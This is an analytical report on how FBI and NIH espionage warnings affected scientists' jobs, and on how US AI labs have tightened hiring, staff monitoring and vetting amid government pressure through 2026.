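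NIH has a serious answer to its critics. Lauer describes a scientist who held a six-month contract at a foreign university and won a foreign grant for a project that NIH was already funding. The American medical school refunded more than $1 million. Another scientist had declared no financial interests but owned most of a $20 million foreign company that sold products based on NIH-funded research. Some scientists kept denying they had a foreign job even after their university showed them the signed contract. Lauer based these scenarios on real cases but writes that the patterns recurred so often that nobody can link a scenario to any one person, which also makes the scenarios hard for outsiders to check. Still, by June 2021 NIH had confirmed undisclosed foreign grants in 147 of the 214 cases, and any employer could discipline a person for that without mentioning espionage.

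Lauer and Valdez add that honest applicants also suffer because NIH can fund only about a fifth of the proposals it receives. They attribute the large share of scientists of Chinese origin to the reach of Chinese talent programmes, some of which openly prefer ethnic Chinese applicants.

The job losses continued after the Science article, and NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative* gives a later figure of 112. It also reports that NIH's director recognised the harm without apologising. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions about 273. In August 2024 the agency published a decision matrix that sets out how it assesses a case (NIH, 2026), but scientists who got into trouble in 2018 had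 no comparable guide.

### MD Anderson Cancer Center

The FBI and the funder both pressured MD Anderson in Houston. The FBI first raised concerns with the center in 2015, and in December 2017 the center agreed to hand over hard drives containing staff emails. Both dates come from *Three Scientists Dismissed from MD Ander Cancer Center Amid “Academic Espionage” Allegations*, published by crypto.news, a weak outlet that was relaying reports from the Houston Chronicle and Science.

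NIH then wrote to MD Anderson in 2018 about conflicts of interest and unreported foreign income among five faculty members. It gave the center 30 days to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas cancer center ousts 3 Chinese scientists over data theft concerns* (2019). MD Anderson received $148 million in NIH grants that year. Its president, Peter Pisters, said that an institution spending taxpayers' money had an obligation to follow up. He was right, but a month is a short time to obtain a contract from a Chinese university, translate it and hear the scientist's response.

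In April 2019 MD Anderson announced that it was removing three of the five researchers. Two of the three resigned soon after it began termination proceedings, according to BioCentury's *MD Anderson ousting researchers after NIH flags threats of foreign influence* (2019). The Cancer Letter's *MD Anderson researchers ousted as NIH and FBI target diversion* (2019) reports that the three had failed to keep grant reviews confidential and had not disclosed outside funding and foreign posts. Leaking a competitor's grant application is serious misconduct at any institution. MD Anderson cleared the other two researchers, the second by the end of May, according to an update to Hou's *Three Researchers Ousted from MD Anderson*.

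MD Anderson did investigate, and it didn't treat all five scientists alike. But the Los Angeles Times had already reported that federal authorities had identified five scientists as "involved in Chinese efforts to steal American research". That is a much more serious accusation than unreported income, and it covered the two scientists whom MD Anderson cleared.

Scientists outside the group of five also came under pressure. BloombergQuint's *The U.S. Is Purging Chinese Americans From Top Cancer Research* describes FBI agents reading scientists' private emails and visiting homes to ask about loyalty. It focuses on the epidemiologist Xifeng Wu, who also left MD Anderson in 2019 and had not been charged with stealing anyone's ideas. Much of what investigators now found suspicious was collaboration that NIH and MD Anderson had encouraged for years.

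### Sherry Chen and the Commerce Department

Chen forecast floods in Ohio for the National Weather Service, which is part of the Commerce Department. On a visit to China in 2012 she met a former classmate who had become a vice minister of water resources, and he asked how the United States pays for reservoir repairs. Back home she looked for an answer and sent him links to public web pages. She also consulted an official at the Army Corps of Engineers, who reported her to Commerce security staff.

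Agents from the department's internal security unit questioned Chen in 2013. They learned she had used a colleague's password to open a federal database of dams. She also gave them the wrong year for her last meeting with the classmate. FBI agents arrested her in October 2014. Prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data and lying about the meeting, then dropped every charge in March 2015, a week before the trial.

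A year later the Commerce Department dismissed her anyway, on largely the same accusations. Chen appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, and in April 2018 an administrative judge ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay. The department appealed. The full board had too few members to decide any case until 2022, so Chen could not return to work despite the ruling. That November the government agreed to pay her $550,000 at once and another $1.25 million over ten years, and she retired.

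Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee had meanwhile investigated the internal unit, the Investigations and Threat Management Service. In a July 2021 report, they accused it of opening cases on flimsy grounds, singling out employees of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent, and acting as a police force without legal authority. The report is harder to dismiss as partisan because many Republican legislators were defending the China Initiative at the time. Two months after the report, the department announced that it would close the unit.

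### Why employers over-react

Warnings cost researchers their jobs partly because universities couldn't check the evidence behind them. A university administrator who sees a slide linking a professor to the Chinese military can't ask to read the underlying intelligence and will probably assume that it exists. In Hu's case, the only basis was a misreading of some press releases. Hu was the person best placed to expose the mistake, but the university was keeping the investigation from him.

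Fear of blame explains Chen's dismissal better than ignorance does, because the Commerce Department had its own investigators and could see that prosecutors had given up. A manager who keeps an employee after a warning will have to answer for it if the employee turns out to be a spy. If the manager dismisses an innocent person, the consequences are usually slower and smaller, and often fall on somebody else. The government took more than six years to settle with Chen, and taxpayers paid. Only one of the five scientists in the Science article had successfully fought her university, winning a large settlement.

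A rough calculation shows why an employer might dismiss someone it believes is probably innocent. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *L* the employer's loss from keeping a guilty employee, and *D* its loss from dismissing an innocent one. Dismissal looks cheaper to the employer whenever *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*). This comparison leaves out the employee's own loss. If a wrongful dismissal costs the employer $1 million and a leak costs it $50 million (invented figures), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so an employer who is 95% sure that the employee is innocent would still expect to save money by dismissing them.

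Mistaken warnings also go uncorrected for too long. Sadiku knew in April 2018 that his original suspicion was probably wrong, but he did not tell the university before the trial three years later. An employer that has already acted on a warning may also not want to hear that it was wrong.

Employers did not always over-react. Tennessee kept Hu on for nearly two years after the first FBI visit, and MD Anderson cleared two people whom its largest public funder had questioned. Employers seem to have judged allegations better when they could look up the facts, such as a contract or a forwarded grant application, than when the claims concerned loyalty or military ties, which only the government could verify.

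### What carries over to an AI lab

Private AI labs don't depend on federal research grants, so no funder can give them 30 days to explain an engineer's outside income. Their staff also don't fill in the grant forms that got so many professors in trouble. The labs therefore don't face the strongest pressure in the NIH cases, although the government has other leverage over them.

In most other respects, an engineer at a lab has less protection than Hu had. Hu had tenure and a faculty senate that argued for him in public, and Chen had a civil-service board. Most American companies employ people at will and can dismiss them without giving a reason, within limits such as discrimination law. A lab can also act less visibly than a university, by taking an engineer off the most sensitive project or letting a contract lapse, and the person may never learn that the FBI had called.

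Almost the same visa problem exists at AI labs. Many lab researchers are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their job, and someone on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing it to find another sponsor or leave. A mistaken dismissal can therefore become permanent if the researcher has to leave before anyone discovers the mistake.

Hu's prosecutors never accused him of stealing trade secrets, while an engineer at a lab may know valuable training methods. The lab therefore has a better reason to take a warning seriously, but a larger *L* also pushes the threshold for dismissal even lower in the calculation above. However, a lab can check far more for itself than a university could. Its records show which files the engineer opened and copied, and Google eventually found Linwei Ding's uploads in such records. If the FBI is concerned about copying, the lab can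 investigate within days. But it would be as helpless as the administrators in Knoxville if the FBI claimed that the engineer had a cousin in the Chinese military.

Competition for talent gives lab staff some protection that most professors lack. A leading researcher is expensive to replace and may join a rival within a week, so a lab loses more from a wrongful dismissal than the University of Tennessee did. Junior engineers on visas are less protected, because a cautious manager can let them go at little expense.

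## What have AI labs changed in hiring and staff security?

Until about 2024, the leading AI labs guarded their secrets much like other software start-ups. They now recruit from the FBI and the CIA, restrict staff access to some rooms, and advise employees not to drink alone in hotel bars. Press reports and the labs' job postings describe many of these changes. The reasons are harder to establish, and government warnings are only one possibility.

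### The position in 2024

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants because of the threat of Chinese espionage. Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that had invested in xAI, was encouraging some of the start-ups it backed to do the same. Neither Google nor OpenAI published its vetting rules, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the checks went beyond confirming an applicant's identity and work history.

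Other accounts from the same month suggest that security inside the labs was still weak. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its leaders told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers worked on their laptops in coffee shops and ran experiments without proper supervision. A security official at one lab was reportedly unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched the lab's own. This reasoning is poor because a thief could keep a stolen model secret. Gladstone also claimed that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the evidence it disclosed did not establish this. It withheld the labs' names to protect its sources, so no lab could respond to specific allegations. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously.

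Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, gave a more detailed account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly unprepared for theft by foreign states, and had sent it to some board members after a security incident. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning and, by his account, told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI later dismissed him over a planning document he had shared with outside researchers, though he said he had removed anything sensitive from it. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

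OpenAI replied that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Neither side has published records of the conversations. Even by his account, it's unclear how much managers objected to the memo's subject and how much to his taking it directly to the board.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI.

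Besides Aschenbrenner, some other OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

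### Checks before hiring

Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it vets personnel strictly, but Anthropic hasn't published what the vetting involves. Its disclosure to investors about applicants with false identities suggests that identity checks are one part. A lab can check any applicant's identity, regardless of birthplace, by comparing their face with their passport, asking former employers whether they remember them, and confirming that the same person turns up on the first day.

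In its job notices, OpenAI mentions background checks, explains how local laws limit the use of criminal records, and promises not to discriminate by national origin. This wording is standard and doesn't show how recruiters behave, but it is hard to reconcile with a formal ban on any nationality.

Anthropic offers to sponsor visas for the people it hires to investigate its staff. Its 2026 *Insider Risk Investigator* notice lists experience with counterintelligence and state-backed attackers as an advantage, but lists no requirement for American citizenship or a security clearance. OpenAI, however, requires its senior investigators to hold a US government clearance, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

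The same article reports that security specialists want companies to go further by examining applicants' finances and social connections, and even by giving them polygraphs. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on applicants, and no lab has confirmed using them.

Deeper checks probably would not have kept out Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI's executives. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, The Washington Post, 2026) reported that he had studied at MIT, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than ten years. A recruiter would have had little reason to reject him apart from his Saudi nationality.

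The labs also have strong reasons not to reject people on that ground. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. Anthropic named American immigration policy as a risk to its business before going public, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). Both companies were therefore asking for easier immigration while they tightened security.

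### Limits on access

Access limits reduce what any one employee can steal, whoever they are working for. AsiaOne's sources said most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their job. Its size and complexity used to offer some protection because an intruder could spend weeks finding anything useful. AI agents can now search it quickly, so an assistant that can read everything may remove that protection. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

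OpenAI says that the repository doesn't contain the model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. One person told AsiaOne's reporters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

OpenAI has also divided up its offices. In July 2025, the Financial Times described "tented" projects, which staff could discuss in shared spaces only with colleagues admitted to the same project. Constantin reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces", and kept public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Staff must wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

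The Korea Daily also reports that Anthropic requires several employees to approve access to its core datasets. When the company tightened its security in May 2025, it described a similar two-person rule for model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit forces a thief to copy the weights slowly, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing, but it does not protect training methods.

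Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit, according to Constantin. Google DeepMind told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking what research to publish because of how China might use it. Withholding research protects it from outsiders, but employees still know what the company has held back.

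### Monitoring staff

Labs use several kinds of software to watch for theft. One collects security records from across the company in one place, another looks for sensitive files leaving the company, and a third flags behavior that differs from an employee's usual pattern. According to Anthropic's job notice, its insider-risk investigators use all three, interview employees, and watch for outside threats to staff. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* notice describes related work, including rules for detecting staff who misuse their access or steal intellectual property.

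An apparent earlier version of Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* job notice focused on hardware forensics and trade secrets. The current one adds "Human Intelligence" to the title and lists people first among the assets the team protects. These changes suggest a broader job, since interviewing colleagues may reveal an employee's debts, relationships and grievances, as well as the copying that a laptop examination would show.

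Google has the best-documented system, a program called Facade that has searched employees' activity and document-access records for suspicious behaviour since 2018. Google engineers explained the design in a 2024 paper. Because real insider thefts are rare, Facade learns from ordinary activity alone. It is trained to distinguish actions that occurred in a given context from actions paired with a context they didn't occur in. The context includes the employee's own history and the colleagues who use the same documents. A salesperson who opens a chip design therefore gets a higher suspicion score than an engineer whose whole team is reading it.

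Google's engineers reported a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003% for a single suspicious action, such as opening a sensitive document without good reason. At that rate, a million innocent openings would produce about three false alarms. Google measured this rate itself, but it is impressive for a company with so many employees.

Facade was already running when Linwei Ding spent about a year copying files. Google hasn't publicly explained why Facade failed to stop him. Ding worked on Google's computing infrastructure, so many of the documents he copied may have looked normal for someone in his job, and he hid where the text came from when he moved it. Comparing employees with their colleagues is a good way to catch someone who opens unfamiliar files, but it is less likely to catch someone who steals the files they use every day.

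### Strangers, hotels and conferences

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised their staff about strangers at industry events and other security risks. At least one of the companies told employees not to drink alone in hotel bars, according to Prokerala. OpenAI's security briefings use stories about Russian intelligence officers who tried to seduce American diplomats by sending women with champagne to their hotel rooms, and later men as well. Staff must also use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, The Korea Daily reports, and company-branded clothing is another concern because it shows strangers where someone works.

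Much of this advice is sensible and cheap to follow, such as using a privacy screen. An employee who has heard about fake romances may find it easier to report one. The advice also applies equally to all employees, wherever they come from.

Some companies have gone further and discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. The New York Times, which Prokerala summarises, did not report that any company adopted the idea. It would be a bad rule, because married people and women can also have affairs or be deceived by a false friend, and researchers kept at home may miss a chance at their next collaboration or job. A lab worried about a particular trip could send two people, lend them laptops with nothing sensitive on them, and talk to them when they return.

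### Recruits from the FBI and the CIA

The labs have brought in former intelligence and FBI officials. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. The national security advisory council it set up in 2025 includes David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director.

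A board member or an adviser may mainly help a company understand Washington and win business there. The appointments of Mahairas and the internal-risk staff may reveal more about security, because these people are closer to the daily decisions about employees.

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives hiring figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment data. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's total rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The labs were growing fast anyway, and the counts depend on which job titles are classed as counterintelligence, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of the exact number of hires.

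The jobs have also become more senior. OpenAI's *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* notice, which a job board posted in August 2024, asked for at least three years' experience. Its *Senior Global Security Investigator* notice asks for at least eight and describes investigations that last several months. 虎嗅网 links the urgency of this recruitment to the recording device in OpenAI's meeting room. But a copy of the *Senior Global Security Investigator* notice that listed counterintelligence as relevant experience was online by August 2025, more than a year before Alfozan's arrest, so the incident may have sped up the hiring but can't have started it.

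### What caused the changes?

Dates rule out some explanations, and the labs or reporters have sometimes given a reason.

| Change | Earliest public sign | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Facade | In use since 2018 | Insider threats in general |
| OpenAI's technical insider-risk investigator | 2024 | A commitment to the White House |
| Anthropic's two-person rule for model weights | May 2025 | Its own safety policy |
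| OpenAI's restricted projects | July 2025 | Foreign spying and suspected copying by the Chinese lab DeepSeek |
| OpenAI's senior investigator | August 2025 | Threats from staff, outsiders and suppliers |
| OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security | August 2026 | Weak internal systems |
| Advice on strangers and hotel bars | 2026 | Approaches by foreign spies |

None of these reasons is a briefing from the FBI or the NCSC. The agencies may still have had some influence. The 2026 advice to staff closely resembles their public warnings, which companies had presumably read. The Financial Times' 2024 article also linked Sequoia's encouragement of vetting to warnings about spy agencies. Recruitment may have spread the FBI's methods more effectively than any briefing, since a security chief with two decades at the bureau brings those methods to the job. The president's offer to help with vetting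 came in June 2026, too late to explain most of the changes.

Government influence is easiest to document for the White House commitment, which wasn't counterintelligence outreach. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies promised the Biden administration that they would invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, particularly for unreleased model weights. In its 2024 notice, OpenAI explicitly presented the investigator's job as part of its commitment. The promise was one of several on AI safety and didn't single out any foreign country.

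The labs' own safety policies gave them another reason to tighten security. Anthropic's policy requires stronger security as its models become more dangerous, because a stolen model could help someone build a weapon. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accuses the company of quietly dropping one security level's commitment to strong protection against insiders. If the critic is right, the policy can't be the main reason Anthropic more than doubled its counterintelligence hiring in 2026.

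Actual losses are a more obvious motive. Google had the Ding case, and OpenAI believed that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. Walls and turnstiles don't prevent distillation, but a company that has just seen a competitor benefit from its work may well tighten all its security at once.

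Other security jobs exist because of government contracts. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* notice is for someone to manage clearances, arrange visits to classified sites and keep the related government records. Applicants must already have top-secret eligibility. OpenAI needs this work done because it serves government customers, and would need it even if no foreign spy had ever approached the company. Classified work can also affect foreign staff more directly than any warning, because clearances generally go only to American citizens. A Canadian engineer, for example, could miss a promising project even if nobody at the lab suspected them of anything.

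Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to intelligence and Pentagon contracts, which it presents as a lifeline for AI companies whose stock-market values may fall. Winning contracts is probably a stronger motive for hiring advisers, such as a former CIA deputy director who can make useful introductions in Washington, than for hiring investigators who read access logs.

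Fake applicants are another cause, and government outreach may have mattered more here. North Korea places remote workers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. The FBI had been warning employers about the scheme since 2022 and had published specific signs that recruiters could use immediately, such as applicants who avoid video calls or want their laptop sent to a different address. But Anthropic hasn't said that its false applicants were North Korean, and any large employer that hires remotely could have discovered the problem itself.

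Investors have given AI labs reasons both to tighten security and to limit it. Sequoia wanted better vetting, and a company preparing to sell shares has to describe its risks and show that it is managing them. But security also slows research. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". AsiaOne reported that extra security layers could also have complicated the stock-market plans of OpenAI and Anthropic.

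These causes overlap, and a lab's board could have considered all of them at the same meeting. Internal records would help to separate them. The link to FBI outreach would be fairly clear if a lab introduced a new check two weeks after an FBI briefing and what the agents said was mentioned in the minutes. The joint outreach strategy that the Senate Intelligence Committee ordered in August 2026 may offer another test, if officials brief some labs months before others and those labs change their practices first.

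The type of change can also indicate its cause. Labs worried about fake workers would probably add identity checks, mostly for remote jobs, and labs with government contracts would probably require clearances on a few teams. A lab reacting to warnings about China might start rejecting Chinese applicants more often, even if their qualifications were the same as before. Only the labs have the figures that would show this, broken down by citizenship and by the stage at which applicants dropped out.

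None of the job notices, company statements and press reports described here documents a lab rejecting or dismissing someone because of an FBI briefing, which would be the most direct evidence that the outreach affects staffing. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, employers don't want to publish it, and the FBI usually won't confirm that it spoke to the company. At the University of Tennessee, the details of the agent's presentation about Anming Hu became public only because the case went to trial.

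### What monitoring does to dissent

Software that looks for spies also records what other employees do. Suppose a safety researcher believes a lab has hidden dangerous test results, and collects evidence before going to a regulator. The researcher opens another team's files, copies some and contacts someone outside the company. In the access logs, this may at first look much like theft. An investigator can tell the difference only by asking about the researcher's motives, and by then the company knows who is about to report it.

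Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A California law in force since January 2026 also protects some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and it requires the biggest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But a legal defence offers limited comfort to someone whose manager has already seen a security alert about them, and the internal channel isn't anonymous in practice if the security team can see who opened the form.

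Aschenbrenner's account shows how an investigation can expand. He said that an OpenAI lawyer asked about his views on AI and his loyalty to the company, and that the company found the document he had shared by searching his messages and files. If his account is accurate, the search began after he had complained to the board, and it gave the company a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI does have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and an employee who sends a planning document to outsiders takes a risk. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers after a leak inquiry.

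Labs could keep the two purposes further apart by requiring someone outside an employee's chain of command to approve any search of their private messages, keeping the security team out of the whistleblowing channel, and recording why each investigation began so an auditor could check later. These steps would slightly slow a real spy hunt. They would also help security, because staff who fear the investigators are less likely to report a strange approach from a consultant, particularly if they have already accepted money.

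The people who anonymously told reporters about OpenAI's weak security wanted the company to protect its technology better, but a system built to catch leaks could have flagged them too.

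## How much pressure can the government put on a lab's staffing decisions?

American officials have no general power to tell a private AI company whom to hire or dismiss. They can refuse someone a security clearance, require a licence before a foreign employee sees certain technology, or offer help that a company finds awkward to decline. In June 2026 the president offered AI companies help with vetting their staff. A week later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving its newest models to foreigners, including those it employs.

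### The offer of help with vetting

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gives the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks on AI systems, securing data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't define that assistance.

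The president addressed the memorandum to the FBI's director, among others, but gave the bureau no role in section 4(c). Government Executive reported that he wanted the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from a passage about getting the best models to national-security staff quickly, and the passage has little to do with protecting the companies from spies.

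Leaving out the FBI is odd because it has the field offices and investigates suspected spies. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and defends networks, is supposed to work through its AI Security Center. That center belongs to a unit that helps defence contractors and other companies resist state hackers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. DCSA, the Pentagon's contractor-security agency, normally does background checks on individuals, and the defence secretary could bring it in. The NCSC could take part through the intelligence director's office.

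The 120 days ended on 3 October. As of early December, no agency appears to have announced a vetting arrangement with an AI lab. The agencies could have met the deadline without vetting anyone, since the partnerships "may" include vetting but don't have to. They could also have arranged vetting without announcing it. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the government's new arrangements with AI companies remained confidential. DiMolfetta (2026) reported, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA's deputy director did not say that month which companies were taking part in a separate, voluntary programme for testing models.

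### What the help could consist of

"Assisting with personnel vetting" could mean anything from a leaflet to a full investigation.

| Form of help | Who decides | What the company learns | Can the person answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | The company | Warning signs, but nothing about an individual | Only if the company asks them |
| Name check | The company | Possibly just that a file exists | Only if someone tells them |
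| Recommendation on access | The company formally, officials in practice | A yes or no, without the evidence | No established right |
| Security clearance | The government, on access to secrets | Whether the person is eligible | Usually, with a hearing and an appeal |

General advice can help a lab assess applicants. An official could tell the lab that a particular Chinese institute works mainly on missiles, or that a scholarship requires its holders to report to a consulate. The lab would then know what to ask an applicant who lists either on a résumé. It would still have to decide how much it matters that someone studied at the institute at 19.

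In a name check, the lab would send officials the names of people it wants to put in sensitive jobs, and the officials would search government files for them. Many Chinese people share the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so some matches will be to the wrong person. A correct match could mean that the person is a suspect or that they once reported a suspicious approach. The check would probably miss an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last month, because the government would not yet have a file on them.

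The Pentagon already screens academics it funds for ties to China, without giving them clearances. It is turning to AI to do this after a watchdog criticised its staffing, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, because software can get the timing and nature of a research partnership wrong. David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) until September 2025, said such tools help find patterns but human analysts have to assess context and intent. DCSA also uses AI in its clearance checks, and an official at the agency described having it make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

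Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) is the fullest proposal for how officials might advise labs on individuals. It would match the depth of vetting to an employee's access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Officials or the lab would review the foreign travel, contacts and business ties of people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a long questionnaire and continuous checks. Officials would keep any sensitive intelligence to themselves and give the lab only a recommendation.

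This would avoid a problem with California law. An employer there who pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must explain the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. He has a point, since a real spy would learn what investigators knew. But the right to a copy also lets an innocent applicant find out that the investigator has confused them with somebody else.

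### Appealing against a refusal

People who are refused a clearance have better protection largely because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer. In the 1950s his employer, a defence contractor, let him go after the Navy withdrew his clearance. The government had relied partly on confidential statements from people Greene could not question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood in this way. President Eisenhower then created a formal procedure for contractors' employees.

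Under that procedure, an engineer facing the loss of a clearance normally gets a written statement of the reasons. The engineer can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and call witnesses, and can appeal to a board if the judge rules against them. The process is slow and favours the government, which resolves doubts in favour of national security and can withhold some secret evidence. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, ordinary courts have rarely reconsidered whether a refusal was justified. But the engineer at least knows about the accusation and can respond to it, for example by explaining that a brother in Shenzhen works as a dentist.

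An engineer at an AI lab would have no such procedure if officials privately advised the lab against giving them access to an unreleased model. As an at-will employer, the lab wouldn't have to explain its decision. NSPM-11 also has a standard clause that prevents anyone from using the memorandum to claim a right against the government in court.

A lab can't solve this by sending everyone through the clearance system, because its training methods are not normally classified. Clearances are also largely limited to citizens, so the foreign researchers whom officials are most likely to question have the least chance of a formal hearing.

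### Questions from Congress

On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to the heads of nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter, which went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those can access model weights, and how that number has changed. They also asked which jobs, if any, it bars Chinese nationals from holding.

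The companies could legally have ignored the letter, which is not a subpoena. But Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and his question about jobs that exclude Chinese nationals is awkward to answer. A company that names no such jobs may look careless to the senators, while one that names several has put in writing that it excludes people because of their nationality. The published text contains no promise to keep the answers confidential. Banks's office gives the deadline as 26 May, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives it as 20 May.

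The senators' questions don't quite fit their argument. They cited a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that relatives or money in mainland China make someone easier to pressure. If so, an American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be under more pressure than a Chinese national whose whole family lives in California. Yet the senators asked the companies to count only Chinese nationals. They also asked what government help the companies would find useful.

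When the House Intelligence Committee took up the subject in July, Feith proposed that the government watch for when a company's technology becomes important enough for a foreign intelligence service to want it. Officials would then offer the company a named contact, better intelligence, voluntary security assessments and guidance on insider threats. The company would face stronger obligations if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

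Feith wanted further measures for the leading AI labs immediately. The government would supply classified intelligence and "investigative and vetting support", and the labs would meet serious standards for monitoring staff and controlling privileged access. He cited the Ding case in support, before the judge overturned the espionage convictions. He said security should address conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, and didn't mention nationality. He didn't say who would decide about a particular employee or how that employee could respond.

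Feith also wanted counterintelligence built into any federal framework for advanced AI. That could be efficient, since a lab would deal with the government once instead of five times. It could also make help with vetting much less voluntary if officials reviewing a new model start to ask who worked on it.

### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before releasing its Mythos and Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers.

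The order restricted foreign staff, as Anthropic confirmed the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) described those affected as the company's non-citizen employees, which is slightly too broad. Under the export rules, "foreign person" includes an engineer on an H-1B visa but not green-card holders or people with refugee status or asylum.

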